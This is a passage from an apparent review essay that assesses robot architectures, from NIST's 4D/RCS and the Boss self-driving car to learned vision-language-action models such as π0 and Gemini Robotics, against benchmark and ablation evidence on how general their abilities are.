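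Later results support Kirsh. In 1993 Brooks's group began work on Cog, a humanoid torso meant to develop human-like abilities through interaction. Over about a decade it learned to track faces, reach for objects and turn a crank, but it did not progress to reasoning. This doesn't prove that reactive layers can't produce reasoning, but Brooks's robots demonstrated little beyond robust movement and simple errands.

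### Inside 4D/RCS

Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built both planning and fast reactions into every layer of 4D/RCS, their architecture for the Army's unmanned vehicles. Its chief designer, James Albus, had started three decades earlier with a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement.

The architecture repeats one kind of unit, called a node. Each node contains four processes:

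- **Sensory processing** selects the relevant part of the input, groups it into objects, and measures and classifies them.
- **World modelling** maintains maps and descriptions of objects, predicts what the sensors should report next, and simulates the results of possible plans.
- **Value judgement** scores those results for cost, risk and benefit.
- **Behaviour generation** proposes plans and carries out the best one.

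Behaviour generation plans by proposing a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the result, and value judgement scores the prediction. The planner keeps the new plan if it scores higher than the best so far. An executor follows the current plan and corrects errors as they arise, so the vehicle can react while the planner is still working. LeCun's actor, world model and cost module divide the work in much the same way, and both designs draw on control engineering.

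The 4D/RCS architecture has eight layers of nodes, and each plans further ahead than the one below, from 0.05 seconds for the servo layer to 24 hours for the battalion layer. Dividing the planning this way saves a great deal of computation. The lowest layer sends out a command every 5 milliseconds, so planning a whole day at that level of detail would take more than 17 million steps. Instead, each layer plans only about five to twelve steps, and all eight together plan fewer than a hundred. Layers that plan further ahead also use larger, coarser maps. The layer that plans half a second ahead uses a map reaching 5 metres with a resolution of 4 centimetres, and the layer that plans a minute ahead uses one reaching 500 metres with a resolution of 4 metres. Both maps are 125 cells from the centre to the edge.

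Albus and colleagues list the commands that each layer accepts. The following chain, put together from those lists, sends a scout vehicle to watch an area from a hill:

| Layer | Plans ahead | New plan every | Command received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section (several vehicles) | 10 min | 1 min | Establish an observation post at point P |
| Vehicle | 1 min | 5 s | Occupy the post at x, y by time t |
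| Mobility subsystem | 5 s | 0.5 s | Go to the hill crest, with a given heading, by time t |
| Primitive | 0.5 s | 0.05 s | Go to a position at a given speed and heading |
| Servo | 0.05 s | 0.005 s | Go to a range and bearing at a given speed |

The servo layer then sends commands to each steering and wheel motor for the next 5 milliseconds. Commands also include conditions, such as the speed limit and the stealthiness setting from 1 to 100 in the hill-crest command, whose goal is typically about 50 metres away. If a fallen log blocks the path, the mobility layer can plan a way round it within about half a second, so the layers above can keep their plans. If it finds no way round, it reports the problem upwards.

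### What Albus claimed and what the vehicles did

Albus saw all this as more than vehicle control. In *RCS*, Albus and Barbera describe the architecture as designed for "any level of intelligent behavior, up to and including human levels of performance" and call it, in many ways, a superset of Soar, ACT-R and Brooks's subsumption architecture. *Engineering of Mind*, a set of slides by Albus (2001), equates imagination with modelling and simulation, emotion with value judgement, and consciousness with the inclusion of oneself in the world model. The slides conclude that engineering a mind is feasible. This is very close to the sufficiency claim.

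Albus and Barbera also respond to John Searle's argument that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it because nothing connects them to the world. They reply that 4D/RCS continually links its symbols to regions of camera images, predicts sensor readings and corrects the symbols when the predictions fail. Searle had already considered robots with cameras in 1980, and answered that camera signals would only give the computer more symbols. Albus and Barbera explain how a symbol can track an object in practice, but not how a computer could understand what the symbol means, which was Searle's question.

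They are more persuasive on the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. A fly can cross a cluttered bookcase without a list of logical statements about it, and a vehicle can compare successive maps to detect what has moved. But maps help mainly with geometry, and do not show, for example, that moving someone's box has made its owner angry.

The vehicles fell well short of the complete design. Albus reported in *4D/RCS*, an April 2002 conference paper, that engineers had more or less completed the planning, modelling and value processes in only the lowest three layers, which look up to five seconds ahead. Sensory processing was less complete. Even so, the vehicles regularly drove more than a kilometre through woods, mud and tall grass without help, and at night they were faster and more reliable than human drivers. But they treated clouds of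 dust as solid obstacles and had to wait for the dust to clear.

In further tests during the winter of 2002–2003, the vehicles covered 550 km of desert, woodland and cluttered urban streets. Albus and Barbera report that the vehicles drove without an operator's help for more than 90% of both the time and the distance. Army scouts had drawn the routes, an operator took over when a vehicle got stuck, and nothing else on the course moved. The result was impressive for its time, but the tests covered only one kind of task and did not evaluate the layers that existed only on paper.

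NIST had also applied earlier versions of the architecture to machine tools, mail handling, mining equipment and underwater vehicles. The engineering method was broadly applicable, but NIST's engineers analysed each new task and wrote the knowledge for it, so the abilities of a mining machine did not transfer to a mail-handling system.

### Soar, ACT-R/E and DIARC on robots

Soar and ACT-R began as theories of human problem solving and memory, and both later contributed to the Common Model of Cognition. Each applies if-then rules to the contents of a small working memory. When Soar's rules do not determine what to do next, it sets a subgoal to resolve the problem and stores the result as a new rule. A teacher could add a puzzle or game to Rosie, a Soar program, by explaining it in English instead of writing code.

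Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory adapted ACT-R for robots as ACT-R/E (E for "embodied"). In a 2013 paper, Greg Trafton and colleagues described robots that used it to follow a person's gaze, play hide-and-seek and model what a teammate was thinking. Hide-and-seek is a good test of integration because the robot has to work out which places a person elsewhere can see.

Such architectures are awkward to use on robots. Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn (2013) explain in *Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures* that the architectures take ready-made objects as input, issue separate actions and work through one reasoning cycle at a time. Robots, however, have to process continuous streams of measurements and react immediately. If a reasoning cycle took two seconds, a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel a metre before it could respond to an obstacle.

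Scheutz and colleagues solved this by running the cognitive architecture as one component inside DIARC, a robot architecture whose other parts keep running in parallel. DIARC turns laser readings into a report such as "doorway, two metres, straight ahead" and passes it to the cognitive architecture, which sends back an intention, such as "turn left", that DIARC can override. They tried this with ACT-R and with ICARUS, Langley's architecture, on a wheeled robot exploring an office. They switched off DIARC's own obstacle avoidance so that the cognitive architecture had to steer. With both architectures, the robot never hit anything or got stuck.

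The trial showed that the connection works in real time, but not that higher-level reasoning improved the robot's performance, because Brooks's robots could already wander and avoid obstacles more than twenty years earlier. Scheutz and colleagues also had to write separate rules for ICARUS and ACT-R, even though the robot and the task were the same.

### Boss and the Urban Challenge

The most demanding public test of hand-designed driving systems was the Urban Challenge, a 2007 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Driverless cars had to carry out missions on the streets of a former air base in California, in traffic with each other and with cars driven by people. The winner was Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe converted by Carnegie Mellon University and its partners. Chris Urmson and colleagues described it in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2008).

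Boss divided planning into three layers. The mission layer used a road map to choose the streets leading to the next checkpoint, and found another route if a road was blocked. The behavioural layer handled traffic rules, deciding, for example, when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction with stop signs. The motion layer produced the path. On a road, it generated several trajectories that ended at slightly different distances from the centre of the lane, and chose the one that best combined progress with avoiding obstacles. In car parks, which had no lanes to follow, it searched through many combinations of position, direction and speed. When Boss got stuck, it tried recovery manoeuvres.

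Eleven cars started the final and six finished. Boss completed the course of about 85 km in 4 hours and 10 minutes, averaging about 20 km/h and finishing roughly 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's car, Junior. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the organisers supplied the road map in advance. Even so, two finalists, from MIT and Cornell, collided at low speed. The two teams analysed the crash together and identified several causes, including a failure to anticipate what the other vehicle was going to do, which is the kind of prediction the ball example requires.

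Boss is good evidence that separate layers can produce competent driving in light traffic. Like 4D/RCS, it made slow decisions about routes in a layer above fast decisions about movement, which gives some support to the claim that these architectures share principles. But its engineers built it from scratch for this competition, and it performed only one kind of task. Adapting it to load a dishwasher would have meant replacing nearly everything except the general idea of layers.

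### Why hand-written knowledge was the bottleneck

The broadest evidence comes from a survey by Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos. *40 Years of Cognitive Architectures* (2020) covers 84 architectures and more than 900 practical projects, in areas including robotics, games, language processing, computer vision and simulations of psychological experiments. The field has therefore covered a wide range of tasks, but the average is only about eleven projects per architecture, and each project usually had its own program and knowledge. Separate demonstrations like these are much weaker evidence of generality than one system that did all the tasks would be. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also found that experimental validation was often thin and that differences between the tests made architectures hard to compare.

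NIST's method for on-road driving shows how much engineers had to work out by hand. In *RCS*, Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff start with driving manuals, traffic laws and expert drivers, and break each task down into rules. In their example, overtaking on a two-lane road, the rule is to move left, pass and return when conditions are good. "Conditions are good" expands into more than thirty checks, covering railway crossings, bridges, toll booths, school buses, delivery vans, spray from the road and cars approaching from behind. Engineers then have to list the objects needed for each check and work out how sharp the sensors must be to recognise them.

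Someone has to think of every relevant condition, and nothing in the rule shows when one is missing. Some conditions also hide a harder problem than the one they solve. One of the checks is that the other vehicles are "driving normally", and writing a program to recognise normal driving is far harder than writing that label. This is a practical example of Brooks's complaint about abstraction. The finished rules for overtaking also don't help with unrelated tasks, such as opening a drawer.

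Defenders of these architectures can reply that the problem was the knowledge, not the architecture. Albus and colleagues say that 4D/RCS does not require knowledge to take a particular form, and that neural networks could in theory do the work of its nodes. Rosie shows that instruction can replace some of the programming. Written rules also have advantages, because an engineer can read them, correct them one at a time and use them without large amounts of training data.

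That is a fair defence of the architectures as engineering frameworks, but it gives less support to the sufficiency claim. If a node can contain any method, it is hard to predict from the diagram what the system will be able to do, and most of the credit for a success belongs to the method in the node. Albus's forecasts illustrate the difference. His slides predicted human-level driving by 2012, and Albus and Barbera later judged that driving with human-like safety and efficiency would be feasible by 2025. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers by then, but they relied heavily on trained networks.

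### AICON and the case against separate modules

Some researchers still design robot systems by hand but question dividing them into modules. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) presents AICON, which uses one network of relationships for both perception and action. It has no separate planner and does not search through possible futures.

The main example is a robot that has to put a cube in a drawer. Designers specify the quantities that matter, such as the positions of the hand, cube and drawer, and the probability that the hand is holding the cube. They also specify how these quantities are related, for instance that a cube in the hand moves with the hand. The robot uses this relationship both to improve its estimate of where the cube is, based on the position of the hand, and to predict how moving the hand would move the cube.

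The goal is a cost that falls as the cube becomes more likely to be in the drawer. AICON follows each chain of relationships from the robot's movements to this cost and calculates how strongly a small change in movement would affect it. It then adjusts the movement along the chain with the strongest effect:

new action = old action − k × (slope of the cost along the steepest path)

Here k sets the size of the adjustment. A simplified example shows how this puts the steps in order. Let p be the probability that the hand is holding the cube, and suppose the "carry the cube" path has a slope of p and the "grasp the cube" path has a slope of 1 − p. While the cube is on the table, p might be 0.05, so grasping dominates, 0.95 to 0.05. After a firm grasp, p might be 0.95, so the slopes are reversed and carrying dominates. If the cube slips and p falls to 0.1, grasping takes over again without anyone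 having to program the recovery. If the drawer is closed, moving the cube cannot yet affect the goal, so the robot opens the drawer first.

AICON answers part of Kirsh's objection to reactive robots, because it carries out several steps in a sensible order without a stored plan. It also combines Brooks's constant sensing with a model. Mengers and colleagues report that real robots using AICON successfully opened drawers, stacked blocks and pushed objects. In the pushing task, success depended heavily on how the parts were connected. AICON succeeded 98% of the time when it reconciled conflicting goals where they met in the network, but 12% of the time when it did so only at the level of the robot's joints.

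AICON still has trouble when progress requires a temporary setback. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player has to move small discs out of the way before moving a large one, and nothing in AICON's rule favors those moves. Mengers and colleagues regard this as a limit of the method and suggest that a separate planner could set AICON's goals for such tasks. A planner would bring back one of the modules that AICON was designed to avoid.

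AICON also depends on hand-written knowledge. Its designers don't have to write the order of the steps or the response to each failure, which makes it less work than the overtaking rules. But they do have to write the relationships between quantities, and a robot without a model of friction cannot handle a task that depends on friction. If a relationship is missing, the robot behaves worse without producing an error message. Mengers and colleagues have used reinforcement learning to choose between paths, and they propose using demonstrations to learn relationships that are hard to write down, such as complicated contact between objects. Under that proposal, people would still decide which quantities belong in the network and which of them are connected.

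## How learned robot systems are built and how they perform

Engineers who build vision-language-action models let training settle the choices that AICON's designers make by hand. They collect recordings of robots doing tasks, usually under a person's remote control, and train a neural network to reproduce the recorded movements. This avoids most of the hand-written knowledge that held back 4D/RCS, so these models are a fairer test of how much a robot architecture can improve with more data.

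### From camera images to movements

One example of a learned robot system is π0, a model that the American company Physical Intelligence published in 2024. Suppose a two-armed robot receives the instruction "put the mug in the sink".

The software first divides each camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Three cameras produce 768 tokens. The words of the instruction also become tokens, and all the tokens pass through a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web before it received any robot data. Each layer combines information across tokens, so the word "mug" can affect how the network processes the patches that show the mug. A smaller network, called the action expert, combines the result with the robot's current joint angles and produces the movement.

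Learned robot systems commonly produce movement commands in one of two ways. One is to output movements as if they were words, as Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) did. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and output the number of a step. If a gripper can move between −5 and +5 centimetres, each step is about 0.04 centimetres wide, and +2 centimetres is step 179. This let engineers reuse a language model almost unchanged, but the largest version produced only one to three commands a second.

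The action expert in π0 instead generates 50 commands at once with a method called flow matching. It starts from random numbers and moves them towards a sensible movement in ten small steps:

new values = old values + 0.1 × predicted direction

For example, if the random starting value for one joint is −0.6 and the right value is 0.4, the direction is +1.0, and the value moves from one to the other in ten steps. During training, engineers mix recorded movements with random noise and train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the recording.

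Starting from random numbers helps when several movements would work. Suppose half the recordings show the arm passing a bowl on the left and half on the right. A network that learned the average would steer the arm into the bowl. With flow matching, the arm goes left or right depending on the starting numbers.

The 50 commands cover one second of movement. The robot carries out the first half second of commands, takes new images and generates another 50. Ordinary control software turns the commands into motor currents.

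This design has no separate planner or world model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies little about whether a network that has learned only short tasks encodes a world model.

Imitation tends to fail on long tasks. A slightly crooked grip puts a mug in a position that no training recording shows, which makes the next movement worse. Even if errors didn't compound, a robot that completed each stage 97% of the time would finish a 20-stage task only 54% of the time.

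### A slow model directing a fast one

A large model can work out which dish to move first, but this may take seconds, and a robot must respond to a slipping plate within a fraction of a second. Many developers therefore use a slow reasoning model to direct a fast control model.

Google DeepMind released a system of this kind in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER for "embodied reasoning"), and its vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2. The reasoning model plans the steps from the user's request and its view of the room, passes them to the action model, tracks progress and tries again if a step fails. In one demonstration, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 was told to put a watering can into a bin on a low shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the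 shelves and put it in place. The system can handle sequences that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

To track progress, the reasoning model has to recognise when a step has begun, ended or gone wrong. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report a score of 91.3% on a test of finding when an event happens in a video. According to Google DeepMind's model card (2026), ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and outputs only text. Engineers can therefore read its instructions easily, but details can get lost between the two models, as they can in a modular driving system.

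Figure, a Californian company, uses three layers in Helix 02, which it released in January 2026:

| Layer | Function | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and reasons about what to do next | Slowest of the three |
| System 1 | Turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for the whole body | 200 |
| System 0 | Keeps the robot balanced and moves the joints towards the targets | 1,000 |

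In the first version of Helix, System 2 sent System 1 a list of numbers instead of a sentence. Training determined what the numbers meant, so they could carry details that nobody had thought to put into words, but engineers could not interpret the numbers.

Learning replaced programming most clearly in System 0. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026) cites Figure's statement that one network with 10 million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained the network in simulation with more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion.

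In Figure's main demonstration, a humanoid robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen without human help. The task took four minutes and 61 actions. The video shows that the system can do this at least once, but Figure did not publish a success rate.

The layers are also improving at different rates. Candelon and Asséo describe a humanoid that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in Beijing in August 2026, faster than any human, and then crashed into a barrier because it could not stop. They attribute the speed to progress in balance and the crash to slower progress in turning perception into action.

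This arrangement resembles the layers of 4D/RCS. Because it reappears in systems that learn most of their behaviour, it gives some support to the shared-principles claim, at least for layered planning. The support is limited because engineers who knew the earlier designs chose the layers in advance. They also had a practical reason to use layers, since large networks are too slow to control motors directly. Layers that formed during training, in a network nobody had divided up, would be stronger evidence.

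### Gemini Robotics 2.5

DeepMind replaced its action model in November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it tested on more than 200 tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), reports DeepMind's results for several of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
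| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are large gains, and several of the tasks involve soft materials or tools, which have long been difficult for robots to handle. But a rise from zero could mean that the new model is more capable in general, or only that its training covered a task the earlier model was never trained on.

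Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, gives DeepMind's summary figure of 30% to 100% as the success rate, while 智东西 gives it as the relative improvement over the earlier model. The range can be relative improvement only if its figures are averages for whole types of task, because the mug task alone improved by about 160%.

The most practical test took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. As 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an Apollo 2 robot took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they had a 96% success rate.

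DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the time each task took or the speed of the line. A 96% success rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to nearly 100% if it came from 25 attempts, but about 95% to 97% if it came from 1,000. If the 96% is the rate for each bracket rather than each container, and errors are independent, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

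Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and dropped only slightly on the real line, according to 智东西. Programming a conventional system for the same job would take far more work. But the 96% comes from a model given extra training for one task, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would do on a job it had just been given.

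The July model's performance depended heavily on which hand it used. With two-fingered grippers, it succeeded at 74.2% of general pick-and-place attempts and 89.6% of precise insertions, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With a five-fingered hand, it screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*. In July, Parada said the team was still working towards human-level dexterity. By November, Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5* stated that the new model "unlocks human-level dexterity". Folding a pair of trousers successfully only 40% of the time would not meet most people's idea of that standard.

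### Physical Intelligence's robots in new homes

Homes vary more than factories, which can keep their bins in the same place. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested whether its π0.5 model could control robots in unfamiliar homes. It trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, along with recordings from other robots and material from the web. It then tested robots in three homes that were not in the training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink, putting things away in a drawer and picking up laundry.

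This model does both the slow and the fast work. It first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it. The robots could clean up kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen, though they still made mistakes. Performance improved with more training homes, and with about 100, the model did nearly as well as one whose training had included the test homes.

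The experiment is good evidence that robots can learn household skills that carry over to new rooms. However, the tasks were familiar, and the experiment tested whether the skills transferred to other kitchens, without testing a different kind of place such as a workshop.

Later in 2025 the company addressed the weakness of imitation with π*0.6, a model that also learns from its own attempts. The robot tries a task, and a person takes over when it is about to fail. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from completing the task at each moment. Engineers use these estimates to label actions as better or worse than expected, train the model on all of them, and then prompt it to produce the better kind.

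The company tested π*0.6 on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. On the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures by about half. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except folding a wide variety of laundry. One robot made coffee for 13 hours, which is much better evidence of reliability than a short video. But the company gave the model extra practice on each of these tasks, as Apptronik did for the car parts, so the model became more reliable at particular jobs rather than capable of a wider range of them.

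### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which is based on LeCun's proposal, learns to predict the consequences of movements and uses the predictions to plan, instead of imitating movements. Assran and colleagues first trained one network on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each video and having the network predict an abstract summary of what was missing. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to predict how the summary would change after a given movement.

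The robot's goal is a photograph of the result, such as a cup in its new position. The planner measures each candidate movement by the distance between two summaries:

cost = | predicted summary after the movement − summary of the goal photograph |

It tries hundreds of random movements, keeps those with the lowest cost, generates new candidates near them and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, and the process starts again with a new image. This is trial and error, whereas LeCun's paper proposed following the slope of the cost.

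Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
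| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With so few attempts, differences of 10 or 15 points mean little, but the advantage in picking up and placing objects is too large to be chance. The result suggests that a robot can learn much about the physical world from video and then needs only a small amount of robot data to use that knowledge. It does not prove that planning with a world model generally beats imitation, because the two systems were also trained on different data, and Octo was far from the strongest imitation model available.

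V-JEPA 2 also planned slowly, taking about 16 seconds to choose each movement, while π0 generates a second of movement in less than a tenth of a second. For picking up and placing an object, people had to supply a sequence of photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. This meant that people had divided the task into steps, which is the configurator's job in LeCun's design.

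### Independent tests

Companies choose the tasks in their announcements, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to partner companies, as 凤凰网科技 notes. Independent evidence therefore comes mostly from tests of models that anyone can download, and much of it dates from 2025.

*RoboArena* (2025), by Atreya and colleagues, tried to make such tests fairer. Researchers at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own objects, rooms and instructions. For each task, an evaluator ran two models without knowing which was which, scored their progress and said which had done better. The project combined more than 600 of these comparisons into a ranking of seven models. Developers would find it hard to prepare for the test because nobody knows the tasks in advance. However, the ranking only shows how the models compare with each other,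 so even the best of the seven may still fail often.

A group at the University of Pennsylvania measured the absolute performance of a version of π0 in its own laboratory, where the model had never been trained. Over more than 300 trials in 2025, the robot completed 42.3% of the average task. It could often find and pick up unfamiliar objects, even against a cluttered background, but it sometimes froze halfway through a task because it had no memory of what it had already done. Langley and colleagues would regard that as a fault in the architecture, since training on more recordings would not give the system a place to store memories.

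The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025, run by a team from Stanford, tested long household tasks in simulation. Competitors received 10,000 recorded demonstrations, about 1,200 hours in total, covering 50 tasks that took more than six minutes on average. The tests put objects in new starting positions. The winning team built its entry on π0.5 and scored 26%, on a scale that gives partial credit for each part of the goal. Simulated physics may cause some failures that would not occur in a real kitchen, but competitors also had demonstrations of every task in the test, which a household robot would not have.

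Changes in the scene can matter even more than the length of the task. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) tested models on these tasks after modest changes, such as moving the camera or changing the robot arm's starting position. Some of these changes cut success from about 95% to below 30%. The paper also found that the models largely ignored the wording of the instructions.

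*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that success rates fell from above 90% to zero when the researchers changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Some models made the same grasping motions even after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. Those models had memorised movements that suited the original layout. Their high scores were therefore poor evidence that they understood the task, and the same doubt applies to any robot tested only in familiar conditions.

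Newer models would probably do better on all these tests. DeepMind's gains within a few months of 2026 show how quickly failure rates can go out of date. But the experiments still show that convincing evidence would have to come from tasks and places that the developer did not choose.

### The shortage of robot data

One reason for these failures is that robots have far less to learn from than chatbots. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need nearly 90,000 years to read them. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, which would take a little over a year to watch. The startup Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, or about 31 years. The comparison is rough because an hour of video contains much more raw data than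 an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive.

Text for training was already online because people had spent decades putting it there for other reasons. Most robot recordings have to be made on purpose, often by a person guiding a machine through each movement in real time. The recordings also depend on the machine, so one made with a two-fingered gripper is of little use for learning to move a hand with 22 joints.

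Developers get round this in several ways. V-JEPA 2 learns mostly from ordinary video, and Figure uses simulation to train its robots to balance. DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, one of its general models, to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of practice runs, according to 智东西. DeepMind also used Argon to analyse videos of failed attempts and identify possible causes. But video does not record how hard a hand is squeezing, and a simulator may get friction or the folds of a cloth wrong.

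Developers can also reuse skills across different robot bodies. Parada reports that a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, usually needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. The detailed results from Google DeepMind (2026) are more mixed. With more data for each task, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one new robot, the SO101, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another, the Dexmate. The model learns from few examples, but its skills do not work immediately on every new robot.

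Because of the data shortage, nobody has yet tried a robot architecture with as much data as language models get, which gives defenders of the sufficiency claim some encouragement. Robots might improve greatly once thousands of them are working and recording what they do. This suggests that the claim remains untested, but the possibility of better results doesn't make the present ones evidence for it.

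### How broad the skills are

A single model that can use tongs, untie ribbons and sort car parts is much more general than any of the hand-designed systems. Engineers don't have to write new rules for each task, and the same basic design works on several types of robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* states that the July model can also complete tasks it was not trained on. Parada calls that model a milestone toward "solving AGI in the physical world".

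DeepMind's results for an earlier model, from 2025, give a more exact idea of where the generality lies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports progress scores, in which 1 is a completed task:

| What was new in the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 |
| Appearance of the scene | 0.81 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.76 |
| Task | 0.70 |
| Movements required | 0.54 |

The robot handled a new tablecloth or an unfamiliar phrase well, but did much worse when it had to move in a new way. This makes sense if the model learned much of what it knows about images and language from the web, where data is plentiful, and what it knows about movement from scarce robot recordings. It also suggests that the system's most general abilities depend least on robotics.

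Like Waymo's cars, the whole layered system uses knowledge from Gemini, which makes it hard to tell how much of its ability comes from its own architecture. If the robot that tidies a room could also explain a tax form, that ability would come from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Experiments that remove or swap the borrowed parts are needed to separate the architecture's contribution from Gemini's.

Taken alone, the action models cover a narrow range, since nearly all of the two hundred tasks involve moving objects by hand for a few seconds or minutes. Success at all of them would add nothing directly to a system's score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which excludes motor skills. The tasks would count under a definition that includes physical work, but a cook, a nurse or a plumber also has to notice problems nobody mentioned, remember what happened last week and work safely for hours.

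*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* grades robots on six levels, from 0 (direct remote control) to 5 (full independence in any setting). It places vision-language-action models at level 3, where a robot follows spoken or written instructions through several steps but needs a person's help when it gets stuck. At level 4, a robot would carry out long jobs and recover from routine failures with nobody on site. The survey found no evidence of a robot doing this for sustained periods across a broad range of work.

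There is therefore no robot yet on which to test the claim that doing housework as well as a person requires general intelligence. Candelon and Asséo expect general-purpose help at home in 10 to 15 years, but their estimate is informal and Asséo has a commercial interest in robotics. How quickly a robot learns may be a better measure of general intelligence than how many chores it can do, since most definitions include picking up new skills. Kanishka Rao of DeepMind acknowledges in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that robots still learn far less efficiently than people.

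## Controlled comparisons of training and architecture

An ablation removes or swaps one part of a system, holds the rest fixed and measures the difference. Researchers have used ablations to test how much robots gain from knowledge learned on the web, and how learning to move affects a model's other abilities. In driving, they have compared single networks with systems that have separate parts or write out a plan. The effect on other abilities matters most for the sufficiency claim, which implies that experience of acting should improve abilities other than acting.

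### What web knowledge adds to robot control

The best-known early experiment used RT-2, the model that outputs movements as if they were words. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained it on recordings that 13 robots made in an office kitchen over 17 months, and ran about 6,000 trials of it and several other models. One of these, RT-1, was trained on the same recordings but not on web images and text. On familiar tasks the two did about equally well, at 91% and 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%.

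RT-2 was also more than a thousand times larger than RT-1, so the team varied size and training separately:

| Model | Training | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 35 million parameters | Robot recordings | 32% |
| RT-2, 5 billion | No web training beforehand | 9% |
| RT-2, 5 billion | Web data, then robot recordings | 42% |
| RT-2, 5 billion | Web data, then both together | 44% |
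| RT-2, 55 billion | Web data, then robot recordings | 52% |
| RT-2, 55 billion | Web data, then both together | 63% |

Web training clearly helped, though the jump from 9% to 44% overstates its effect. RT-1 reached 32% with less than a hundredth of the parameters, so the larger network probably scored only 9% because it was trained on too few recordings for its size.

The knowledge that carried over was about objects and words. RT-2 could follow an instruction to move a banana "near the sum of two plus one", and its larger version succeeded at 60% of instructions involving symbols, reasoning or recognising people, compared with 17% for RT-1. But Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 gained no new motions. For example, it could not wipe with a towel because no robot recording showed that motion.

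*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found a similar benefit for planning. The PaLM-E model reads camera images and writes the next step in words, which a separate controller carries out. In a simulated block-stacking task with only 320 examples of each type of problem, a 12-billion-parameter version planned correctly about 32% of the time when trained on data from that robot alone. Adding web data and recordings from other robots raised this to about 74%. Web data made up more than 90% of the mixture, but the comparison added both sources at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

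### Whether a better general model makes a better robot

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vision-language models that answer questions best also make the best robot controllers, as one might expect if general knowledge helps a robot act. They turned nine models into controllers in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters to each. They trained every model on the same recordings and tested it in three simulators.

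General ability predicted success in only one simulator, Calvin, where the score is the average number of tasks completed out of five. Models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored about 3.9 to 4.1, and the oldest-style model, Kosmos-2, came last with 3.1. In another simulator, SimplerEnv, Kosmos-2 came first with 60%, and the largest Qwen model came last with 45%.

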